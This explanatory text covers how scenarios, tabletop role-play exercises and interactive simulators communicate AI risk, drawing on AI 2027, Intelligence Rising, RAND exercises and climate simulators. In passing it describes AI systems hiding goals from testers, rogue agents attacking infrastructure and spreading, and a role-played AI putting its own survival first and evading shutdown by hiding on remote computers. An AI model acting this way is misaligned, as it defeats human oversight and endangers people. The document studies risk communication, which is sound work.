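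People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

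Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reported that people thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic.

Imagining something can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle pain, and others were given vague or internal ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students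 who only read about them. Imagining the vague symptoms made students think they were less likely to catch it.

These experiments suggest that an AI scenario could distort people's judgement in either direction, whatever the evidence for the events in it. Readers may find a tense meeting between executives too believable because most of them can picture one easily. They may also be too doubtful that an AI system would hide its goals from the engineers who test it, since few of them can picture that. The experiments used short descriptions of simple events, so they don't show how large these effects would be after someone reads a long story about AI. Exponential growth bias could also make readers doubt the parts of a scenario where events move fast.

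The response to *AI 2027* shows how a date in a scenario's title can obscure its authors' uncertainty. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo told a critic that the authors' median forecasts for human-level AI had been later than 2027. His own was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. The critic replied that many people still associated the project with a confident forecast of 2027. The title made that mistake easy to make, though the critic's reply is only one reader's impression.

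It is equally a mistake to dismiss a danger because one story about it is unlikely. If three chains of events could lead to the same disaster, each has a 10% chance, and at most one can happen, together they give the disaster a 30% chance. A critic who finds an implausible step in one chain has only given a reason to doubt that chain.

#### Branches, probabilities and early signs

Branches can help readers keep other outcomes in mind. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) found that people who explained a second plausible outcome were less biased towards the first. The two endings of *AI 2027* help only partly, because they separate after AI research has already become extremely fast. A reader who doubts that speedup needs an earlier branch, perhaps one in which AI writes nearly all the code but researchers still wait months for experimental results.

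Probabilities are harder to include. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* notes that it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) It suggests using footnotes and expandable boxes instead. Each should give the chance of a step assuming the earlier steps have happened, so that readers can multiply the numbers correctly.

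Early signs let readers check which branch events are following. A useful sign has a number and a date, and differs between the branches. Rising revenue is a poor sign because it would fit almost any branch. The speed-up of AI research is a better one. Both the 1.9-fold figure in *AI 2027* and the think tank's threefold threshold could be used, if somebody measures the speed-up well.

### Testing a policy by writing it out

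The AI Futures Project proposes that anyone who recommends an AI policy should write a plausible scenario in which a government adopts the policy and the world gets better as a result. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the scenario could gain by acting differently. If it seems impossible to write such a scenario, the policy probably has a serious weakness.

The organisation found a gap in its own plan for the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI system that could program better than people. While writing the scenario, it realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It therefore added an urgent programme, earlier in the story, to develop that technology. It is easy to recommend a pause without noticing the delay this work would involve.

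A short scenario can be enough. Here is one for the minimum testing period that could stop three companies from cutting their safety tests:

> In March, a new law requires 12 weeks of safety tests before a company releases an AI model. In April, Company A finishes a model and begins the tests. It can't sell the model yet, but its engineers use it to build the next one. In July, the tests reveal a serious fault. By then the model has written much of its successor's code. In August, Company B learns how much time Company A saved and starts using its own untested model in the same way.

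The law slows the race to release products but leaves the research loop running inside each company. Its supporters could require some tests before a company uses a model internally, then rewrite the scenario to see how the companies would react.

Similarly, the AI Futures Project sees no point in the crisis over Agent-4 at which a law holding AI companies liable for harm would affect what OpenBrain does next. Supporters could reply that liability is meant to reduce everyday misuse, not to stop a race. The AI Futures Project accepts that a modest policy may solve only part of the problem, but suggests asking how likely it is that a situation will arise in which the policy would help.

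In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader objected that political leaders often act on impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their own interests may be unrealistic. The reply was that a plan may rely on somebody acting against their interests if its author gives a good reason to expect it. That seems fair, but it relies on the judgment of the author, who usually wants the policy to succeed. Asking an opponent of the policy to write a second version would make the test harder to pass. Even then, one successful story shows only that the policy could work, so the policy should also be tested in scenarios with different starting conditions.

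In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a long scenario based on its own recommendations, in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a plan they think is plausible enough to aim for, not a prediction. Anyone presenting it alongside *AI 2027* should make that clear, since the titles look alike.

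Writing out the plan in detail gave readers something specific to criticise. One comment under the announcement argued that the plan overlooked the possibility that the American government would take over the AI companies. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, predicted that the story would make the future seem more understandable and relatable than it will be. That could be a problem for any scenario about many interacting AI agents, because a story is easiest to follow when a few characters make the important decisions. A writer can reduce this problem by including an event that nobody in the story chose, such as a flash crash.

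### What readers learn from a scenario

There appears to be no published controlled study of what people understand after reading *AI 2027* or either set of contrasting futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) includes a public engagement exercise on how people perceived its first set of futures. The exercise can show which futures worry or appeal to people, but someone may have a strong opinion about Take-Off without understanding what causes it.

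A fair experiment would randomly assign people to read either a scenario or the same facts as a list. Both groups would then answer a question about something that doesn't happen in the story, such as what DeepCent would do if OpenBrain paused for two months and announced it publicly. People who understand the feedback loop could work out an answer and say what it depends on, while those who remember only the plot would have to guess.

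## Running role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, which organisers often call a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a situation and the participants choose what their company or government will do. For example, somebody playing DeepCent has to decide what to do when OpenBrain pauses. The facilitator then tells the participants what happened and starts the next round.

Role-play is well suited to explaining feedback loops because no one scripts the outcome. Each player makes a move that seems sensible from their own position, and that move creates a problem for the others in the next round. After a few rounds, the group may have produced a race that nobody wanted, and the players can trace it back through their own decisions.

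### A race in three rounds

A small example shows how the loop arises. Two AI companies have 10 engineers each. In every round, each company secretly decides how many engineers will build its next model and how many will test it. The company with more builders releases the better model and earns 2 points. If they tie, each earns 1. Each tester can check one builder's work, and every builder without a tester adds 1 point to a shared risk score, which never goes down.

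Both companies normally have 5 builders and 5 testers. Suppose each expects the other to repeat its last decision and adds just enough builders to get ahead. In round 1, both expect 5 builders and choose 6. In round 2, both expect 6 and choose 7, and in round 3 both choose 8.

A third player, the regulator, can require both companies to keep 5 testers. The regulator sees round 1's figures when the round ends but needs all of round 2 to pass the rule, so the rule applies only from round 3.

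| Round | Builders and testers at each company if there is no rule | Total risk with no rule | Total risk if the rule starts in round 3 | Total risk if it starts in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

The companies tie every time, so each ends with 3 points. They would have earned the same 3 points, with no risk, if both had kept 5 testers throughout. But if only one company had kept 5 testers, it would have lost every round and scored nothing.

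Acting one round late triples the final risk, from 4 to 12. The late rule stops the risk from growing but can't remove what has already accumulated.

Real players won't follow this formula. One may jump straight to 10 builders, or the two may agree to stay at 5. The facilitator should allow both and watch whether any agreement holds, because either company can gain a point by secretly breaking it.

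### Choosing the rules

Each link in the loop needs a player who can act on it and whose goal conflicts with another player's. The players also need some freedom to surprise one another. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) suggests that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

The organiser then decides how much imaginary time each round covers. Rounds of a few weeks show how people react to one another in a crisis, while rounds of a year or more leave time for a law or a new chip factory to have an effect. If AI is speeding up research in the story, keeping the rounds the same length and fitting more new technology into each successive one helps players feel the acceleration.

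If players announce their moves in turn, the last player can simply respond to the others. Writing the moves down and revealing them together makes everyone guess what their rivals will do, as real companies have to. Some games also let players keep a move secret after the round, so they can break a promise without anyone noticing.

Someone also has to decide whether a move works. A facilitator can judge any idea the players think of, but their opinions then become facts in the game. Dice make the results less personal, although someone still has to choose the odds. Some climate role-plays use En-ROADS, a computer simulator, to work out the consequences.

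The facilitator can build in delay simply by making a decision take effect a round later or by giving a player figures that are a round old. A regulator whose decision is delayed may see the problem clearly but be unable to stop it in time, while one working from old figures may respond to a problem that has already changed.

People who play through a loop may not recognise it. Many players of the beer-supply game blamed the customers for swings that the players themselves had caused. The debrief, the discussion after the last round, is therefore the most important part for teaching feedback. Avin and colleagues use it to reveal the hidden moves, ask players how well they met their goals and what surprised them, and record any objections to the facilitator's decisions. An organiser could also ask each player what they were reacting to in each round, and draw the answers as arrows on a board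 until they form a circle.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI exercise is Intelligence Rising. It began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two Oxford researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, tried out a role-play about AI strategy. For the first two years it had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, and the facilitator decided what happened. By the time Avin and colleagues published their paper in 2020, they had held more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants and had begun to add fixed roles and rules for research.

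*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that followed. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a new law to a naval blockade, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep their actions secret.

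The facilitator then works out all the results together, using dice and each team's scores for money, diplomatic influence, military strength and cyber power. Teams move up through four levels of technology by doing research. The highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New AI products also bring "concerns", harms that can reduce a shared global stability score unless somebody deals with them. A team that deploys the most advanced AI has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

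A full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, and a shortened one about three. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios they had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it further without success. That length is an obstacle for busy officials.

#### Patterns in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The three main facilitators were also designers of the game. A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the notes from their own sessions. The facilitators separately listed recurring patterns, then grouped them into 12 themes in a discussion led by Saeri.

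Several of these themes concern the race between companies, which almost always happened when research was public. The companies competed for researchers, chips and data. They told governments that safety mattered but put little effort into it themselves until late in the game. Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. Each then had to roll for safety, and a single failure could spoil the outcome for everyone.

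The companies usually sided with their own governments, which turned the commercial race into a national one. American companies sometimes agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for money or favourable rules. Spying and cyberattacks were common. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked near the end to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

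Governments in the exercises tended to react late. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to building the most advanced AI. In the facilitators' example, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. American elections often upset earlier agreements.

The best results came from cooperation that began early and included ways to check that everyone was complying. Pausing before the most advanced AI also helped. But teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team broke the agreement. No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

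These findings come from 43 games, only 17 of which had a completed record form, so the facilitators relied on memory for much of the rest. Because they had discussed their games with one another for years, similar recollections from different facilitators are not independent observations. Most of the patterns are described with words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts. They are useful as a list of things to watch for, but a reader can't tell whether a pattern appeared in 25 games or 40.

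### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a shorter, two-hour exercise that needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 participants play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

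Participants found that the right response depended on who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but needed China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. They thought doing both would be very hard, so they wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be infected, and wanted a private channel to China in place before any crisis.

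RAND's exercise teaches people about acting before they have the facts, but it teaches them little about races. RAND writes both turns in advance and nobody plays China, so the committee's first decision can't provoke a rival into making the second turn worse. An organiser could add that loop by splitting the room into two committees and turning each one's decisions into the other's next intelligence report.

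The four runs had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Eleven of the officials took part in the same run. Note-takers recorded the questions people asked and the powers and plans they wished they had. Smith and colleagues used these notes to suggest preparations for a real crisis, but did not measure what the participants had learned. RAND has also run exercises in Europe, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The second turn introduces a powerful model that is harder to monitor because its developer has released it openly.

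### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. According to the AI 2027 website, the players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, just after China steals OpenBrain's model.

The AI researcher Steven Adler describes one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people played roles that included an American president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everybody working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI. A roll of the dice determined its values, and it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. Adler points out that a real superintelligence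 would probably think of better plans than a human player could.

Another participant's account, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, shows how an exercise can make a delay memorable. In a session in Washington, the AI obviously went rogue, and the players shut it down internationally and unplugged its servers. This took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players decided they had lost.

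These accounts show how the exercise can feel to players, but not how often people react this way or whether they learn anything lasting. People who had a dull afternoon are less likely to write about it. The Washington group reached its verdict through discussion, in which the players largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably outwit everyone. Their defeat therefore reflects what they believed about superintelligence and is not evidence that a shutdown lasting a few months would fail.

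### Whether the rules produce the lesson

A game can lead players to a conclusion that its designers built into it. In the three-round example, companies earn points for getting ahead and lose none for creating risk, so the scoring encourages a race. Suppose instead that each company lost 1 point for every point of risk it created. A company that chose 6 builders against a rival's 5 would then gain 1 point and lose 2, so neither company would have a reason to start racing.

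The designers of Intelligence Rising acknowledge doing something similar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they made companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, so that players would realise it might be faster than they had assumed. The finding that governments usually fall behind is therefore weak evidence about real governments. The finding that China can nationalise its AI companies more easily than the US has the same problem, because the facilitator could require extra dice rolls from the American team to represent opposition in Congress or the courts.

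The rules have less influence on some patterns. For example, facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the two teams spent most of their turns planning together. Most of the players were European or American, so their cooperation may show what they believe about China rather than how China would act.

The AI Futures Project's exercise also carries a risk of circular reasoning. Earlier role-plays helped shape *AI 2027*, which now sets the pace of AI progress in the exercise. If new players reach an ending like one in the scenario, the similarity doesn't independently confirm either ending.

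The designers of Intelligence Rising reply that AI has since progressed at closer to the game's fast pace than they expected. They add that a fast pace lets players deal with very advanced AI while world politics is still familiar. Avin and colleagues tell players about this bias in every debrief. And because players can propose almost any policy, the rules don't fully determine what happens.

The reply about pace is reasonable, but it justifies only the speed of the technology, not the assumption that governments are slow. Participants can indeed propose any policy, but the facilitator still decides whether it works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that their own views shape the game, and want other teams to design exercises so that researchers can compare the results.

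Changing one rule at a time would be a more direct test. If companies still race when the regulator acts promptly, or when accidents cost them money, the race depends less on that rule. RAND plans something similar for future runs of Robot Insurgency, in which participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. This would show whether those advantages change their decisions.

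### Evidence that players learn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that some players changed their beliefs considerably. In their view, players became more willing to discuss dramatic changes from AI, less confident in their own plans and better at understanding other people's motives. They describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games, and refer to a separate study based on surveys and interviews. Enthusiasm right after a game could reflect understanding, worry or enjoyment.

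The players were also unusually interested in the subject. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people already worry about AI. The other clients included universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, but the published list has no category for governments. In 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. A sceptical minister might react quite differently from someone who chose to spend an afternoon on AI risk.

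Facilitators noticed that players first discussed privacy, misinformation and bias, and later moved on to catastrophic risks. But the later turns contain more powerful AI, so players would have to change the subject even if they had learned nothing from the game.

Experiments in other fields provide some evidence for role-play. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in real conflicts. People who only imagined themselves in the other side's position predicted badly, even when they were experts. Groups that took on the roles and interacted predicted the decisions much more accurately. This supports the idea that interaction can reveal things people miss when they think alone. But the experiments tested whether a group's decision matched what had happened, not whether its members understood why. Also, no one can yet check a game about superintelligence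 against a real outcome.

Other experiments suggest that playing a role can bias people's judgment. Avin and colleagues also cite a 1961 study by Cyert, March and Starbuck, in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they played. In a 1995 study by Babcock and colleagues, people interpreted the same briefing material in ways that suited their assigned side. Someone who spends four hours as an AI company's chief executive may therefore understand the pressure to release a model but underestimate the regulator's problems. The three-round race is short enough to play again with the roles swapped, so that the person who played the chief executive has to write a rule using the previous round's figures.

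## Building interactive simulators and other interfaces

A simulator is an interactive model that shows the result as soon as the user changes an assumption or policy. One person can use it to repeat a decision thirty times in an hour, changing one thing each time, while a group can replay a role-play once or twice in an afternoon.

The best-tested simulator is En-ROADS, a free online climate policy model from the non-profit Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management. Users move sliders for carbon prices, electric transport and other factors, and watch the projected global temperature for 2100 change. Several interactive models of AI progress work similarly, but researchers have tested them far less.

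### Why users should predict first

de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, in *Simulations, Games, and Modeling Tools for Learning*, describe a form of learning in which people change a variable, experience the consequences and adapt what they know. The question about AI chips could work this way. A simulator would draw the number of chips in use as a line, with a slider for monthly installations. Someone who thinks the total falls as soon as installations do would move the slider down, expect the line to drop, and see it go on rising until installations fell below retirements.

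A simulator's result surprises users only if they expected something else. A user who just moves a slider and sees a line go up may not find it notable. *Designing for impact* (Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman, 2026) describes En-ROADS sessions in which participants say what they expect before each run, then discuss why the result differed.

A written prediction also discourages aimless clicking. *Narrative visualizations*, a review of ways to present accumulating risks, warns that people may change controls at random and may lose interest with too little or too much guidance. It also describes a disease-spread simulation that improved people's understanding and increased their trust in social distancing advice. This result is encouraging for simulators of AI risk because the simulation dealt with exponential growth.

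### Controls, speed and guidance

En-ROADS has about 250 adjustable parameters and 180 graphs, but a new user sees only the main policies and outcomes. The rest are one layer down, for people who want to question an assumption. This design fits Kleinberg and Marsh's finding that small diagrams led to better decisions than large ones. The top layer of an AI simulator might have five or six controls, chosen because they affect the results.

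Hiding the other controls is a problem if the most doubtful assumption is among them. A disputed number that could reverse the result belongs on the first screen, even if its name is technical, with a plain description such as "How much does better AI speed up AI research?" instead of "research elasticity".

The model should respond fast enough that users can connect the result with what they did. But speed also makes trial and error easy, so a user can find settings that work without learning why. An AI simulator could slow users down at just one point, by having them sketch the line they expect before it draws the model's line.

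En-ROADS sessions also have a facilitator, who invites participants to test their own ideas. *The Climate Action Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues, 2020) introduced a role-play version in which participants represent governments, energy companies and other groups at an imaginary United Nations conference. The simulator calculates how their combined decisions would affect the climate. A facilitator costs money and limits how many people can take part, so it matters whether people learn as much from the software without one.

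### What people learned in En-ROADS sessions

The most detailed results come from an earlier role-play that used C-ROADS, a sister model. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* compares participants' answers before and after the role-play and reports the changes as effect sizes (the average change divided by the spread between people). By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

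| What the survey measured | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of the impacts of climate change | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.28 |

The first two rows show equal effect sizes for very different changes. The share of people who understood accumulation rose from 33% to 50%. The score for knowledge of impacts rose only from 0.89 to 0.92 out of 1, but the effect size is the same because people's initial scores varied so little. An explainer should therefore ask for the scores as well as the effect sizes. In this case, the scores show that half of the participants still misunderstood accumulation after a session built around it.

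The same research found that people whose feelings about climate change had intensified also tended to want to learn and do more, while people whose knowledge had improved did not. This is only a correlation, but a good reason to measure understanding, concern and readiness to act separately.

*Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,246 people who took part in the En-ROADS role-play. It reported that gains in knowledge and engagement from one session lasted for six months, whatever the participants' backgrounds or political values. Participants also took real-world actions, but according to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), the participants themselves attributed these actions to the simulation, and some might have taken steps such as insulating their homes without it.

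*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to AI policy because it involved people with power. It covered 949 people in 37 workshops and role-plays. They included state representatives, diplomats and executives, according to MIT Sloan's *Interactive simulation motivates climate action at the top* (2026). Afterwards, participants were better at recognising that carbon pricing and energy-efficient buildings have a large effect, and that planting trees has a small one. Climate change mattered more to them personally, and they felt more able to do something about it. Online sessions worked about as well as meetings in person.

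Only about 290 of the 949 participants completed matching surveys before and after their workshop. If the other 660 or so learned nothing, the average gain across all participants was less than a third of the gain among those who replied. That assumption is pessimistic, but people who enjoyed a workshop are probably more likely to complete a survey about it. The researchers also interviewed 42 participants, under 5% of the total, and most said they had taken or planned some action, such as introducing a carbon price inside their company.

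Before-and-after surveys also can't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the facilitator, the discussion or simply spending hours on the subject. A quarter of the interviewees said that talking to other participants had influenced what they learned and planned to do. Several of the researchers work for the organisations that develop En-ROADS. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but an independent team should try to replicate them.

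Public behaviour would be a stronger measure of a simulator's effect than a survey. *The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* uses the tweets of 140 policymakers who had tried the simulator and 447 who had not. But officials who accept an invitation to a climate workshop may already talk about the climate more than others do. Inviting officials at random from a list, and comparing everyone invited with everyone else on it, would avoid this selection bias.

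### The simulator on its own

An experiment with students at the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university, tested En-ROADS without a facilitator or role-play. The analysis included 249 participants aged 19 to 63, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups had eight minutes to find policies that would limit warming to 1.5°C by 2100. One explored freely, one received extra information about the controls, and one followed step-by-step advice. The fourth group spent the same time studying two screenshots, one of which showed a solution.

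People who used the simulator were much more likely to agree that tools like En-ROADS helped them tell effective climate policies from ineffective ones. Group membership explained about a fifth of the variation in answers, and those who explored the simulator with extra information were the most confident. But the simulator made no significant difference to how the four groups judged nine real political proposals. It also did not significantly change people's sense of urgency, emotional concern or motivation to act.

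The simulator did seem to change which measures people thought were effective, but not always in the direction that the facilitated workshops did:

| Measure | Decision-makers after a facilitated session | Students using the simulator alone, compared with the screenshot group |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon pricing | Better at recognising its large effect | Rated it more effective |
| Energy-efficient buildings | Better at recognising their large effect | Rated them less effective |
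| New zero-carbon technology | Better at recognising its small effect | Rated a breakthrough more effective |
| Carbon removal | Better at recognising its small effect | More often chose it as the most influential factor |

The two studies agree only on carbon pricing, possibly because a facilitator corrects hasty conclusions. A student with two minutes left and a temperature still above 1.5°C may decide that only some big technological fix could lower it enough, while a facilitator would ask how soon the technology could be ready. But the studies also asked different questions, and the screenshot group had already seen a worked solution, which could have influenced its ratings. The students' results are also uncertain because the researchers compared ratings of nine measures, and none of the differences was large enough to remain statistically significant under a strict correction for that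 many comparisons.

It is also uncertain whether concern and motivation really stayed the same, because the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The earlier role-play produced effects of 0.20 to 0.38, so a simulator that worked equally well could easily have appeared to have no effect. The safest conclusion is that eight minutes alone with a simulator makes people feel more capable, which is not evidence that they understand the subject.

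Researchers have also started to compare versions of the interface. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* lists a 2026 preprint by Fischer, Boschert and colleagues that compares graphs with animation. It covers learning, motivation and metacognition, which includes how well people judge their own understanding. Tests of an AI simulator need to measure metacognition too, because an attractive animation could increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge.

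### What carries over from climate to AI

The teaching methods carry over fairly well from climate to AI. People misjudge accumulation whether the stock is carbon dioxide or AI chips, and a simulator can show them the mistake. Asking people to predict the result before they run the simulator, and having someone lead the discussion, should help with both subjects.

A simulator of AI growth would lack the authority of the climate simulator En-ROADS. Kapmeier and colleagues calibrate En-ROADS to historical data and test its projections against several independent climate and energy models. Its core calculation, how much warming follows from a given amount of greenhouse gas, rests on well-established physics. Its economic estimates, such as how quickly drivers would switch to electric cars, are less certain but draw on decades of data on prices and energy use. Models of AI growth draw on only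 a few years of data, and they depend most on how much improvements in AI speed up AI research, which nobody has measured well.

This also affects what a test of learning can show. When decision-makers improved at recognising high-impact climate policies, the researchers could call it a gain in knowledge because there is broad evidence about which policies have a high impact. If someone used an AI simulator and then ranked policies in the same order as the simulator, they might only have absorbed its designers' opinions. A fair test of learning about AI would use questions about conditions, such as what would have to be true for progress to slow down. People could answer these correctly whether or not they expected a slowdown.

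Users may not raise these doubts themselves. In a 2026 case study, students working with En-ROADS handled complexity and other people's perspectives well but showed scepticism less consistently. A facilitator for an AI simulator could end the session by asking each person to name the assumption they trust least, then change it in front of the group.

### Interactive models of AI progress

Three models let users explore how fast AI might advance. Tom Davidson published the oldest in 2023, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to all of it. Davidson's median estimate was about three years. In the model, better AI takes over more research and attracts more investment, which both improve AI further. Two of the main settings are how much computing power is needed to train an AI that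 can do all cognitive work and how much less is needed to train one that can do 20% of it.

Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, focuses on the economy. In the model, AI does more of the work, output grows, and investors spend part of the proceeds on chips and research that let AI do still more. A finance ministry might find it the most useful of the three because it calculates how investment responds instead of requiring users to enter a spending forecast.

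The AI Futures Project released its current model in December 2025 to replace the separate forecasts behind *AI 2027*. It is the newest of the three models and the only one that starts from METR's time horizons. In it, AI first takes over the coding in AI research, then gets better at choosing which experiments to run, and then may far surpass human researchers. Davidson's model has default settings that are older than most of today's AI systems, so it is now more useful for showing how the feedback loop works than for predicting dates.

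All three show reinforcing feedback and some limits on it, such as ideas getting harder to find, but they have no equivalent of the public anger and regulation that push back in the AI pause model. A user could move every slider without noticing this, because sliders change a model's numbers but not its loops. A small causal loop diagram next to the controls, with the missing loops drawn in grey, would help.

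There appears to be no published study of what people learn from any of the three. Their obvious audience so far is people who already follow AI forecasting closely and know what the controls mean.

Some disputed settings matter less than they seem to. One setting in the AI Futures Project's model is how long an AI's time horizon must be before it can take over all the coding at an AI company. Suppose one expert says a working year and another says ten. A tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings, so if time horizons double every four months, the second expert's date is only about 13 months later. An interface could show this by letting users enter both answers and showing the two dates on the same timeline.

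### When one control reverses the advice

Other settings can turn a recommendation round. Take the strength of the AI research loop in Cunningham and colleagues' growth model, where progress accelerates only if the strength is above 1. A very small simulator of this loop needs one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *gA*ˢ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which starts at 1, *s* is the strength of the loop, and *g* is the starting growth rate. Here *g* is 1 a year, which would multiply efficiency by about 2.7 every year if the rate never changed.

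Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before efficiency increases 100-fold. It can afford either a basic set of tests, which would be ready in two years, or a full inspectorate, which would work better but take four. The inspectorate is the better choice if it is ready in time.

| Loop strength (*s*) | Efficiency after 1 year | Time until a 100-fold increase | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
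| 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 years | Full inspectorate |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 years | Full inspectorate |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 years | Basic tests |

Nobody can rule out any of these values. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimates put the loop below the threshold of 1 but suggest it may be getting stronger. Waiting for more data wouldn't settle this quickly, because the three cases look much alike after a year.

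If the slider starts at 1.0, the simulator shows the inspectorate ready seven months early. A careful official might also try 0.9, see the margin grow to almost two years, and stop without trying 1.1, which would show the inspectorate about four months late.

The interface shouldn't leave this discovery to chance. It could mark the point on the slider where the advice changes, which is at about 1.06, and shade the range that experts consider plausible. A message underneath would stay visible wherever the user put the slider:

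> The full inspectorate will be ready in time only if loop strength is below about 1.06. Current evidence does not show whether it is.

The inspectorate is the better choice across 65% of the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If designers added this figure, readers would take it for a 65% chance that the inspectorate is better, which would be correct only if every value in the range were equally likely.

The point where the advice changes also depends on the other settings. If *g* is 0.8 instead of 1, the point moves from 1.06 to about 1.17, so a loop strength of 1.1 now favours the inspectorate. Such combinations would be easier to find on a square map than with a second slider. The map would have loop strength along one side, starting growth along the other, and a colour for each choice. Users could find the settings they believe are right and see how close they are to the border between choices.

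A simulator can also help people who disagree about AI find out whether they need to settle the argument. Two ministers whose estimates are 0.8 and 1.0 would both build the inspectorate. If one of them instead estimated 1.2, they could look for a plan that works under both estimates, such as starting with basic tests and expanding them into an inspectorate.

### Interfaces that explain risks without simulating them

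The Atlas of AI Risks, by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, is an interactive visualisation that shows people without technical training the uses of a technology and the risks and benefits of each. The researchers asked 40 people what such a tool should do, then built the example around facial recognition and tested it on 140 people chosen to reflect the American population. Participants found it easier to use and better looking than a simpler visualisation, and thought it gave a more balanced picture of risks and benefits.

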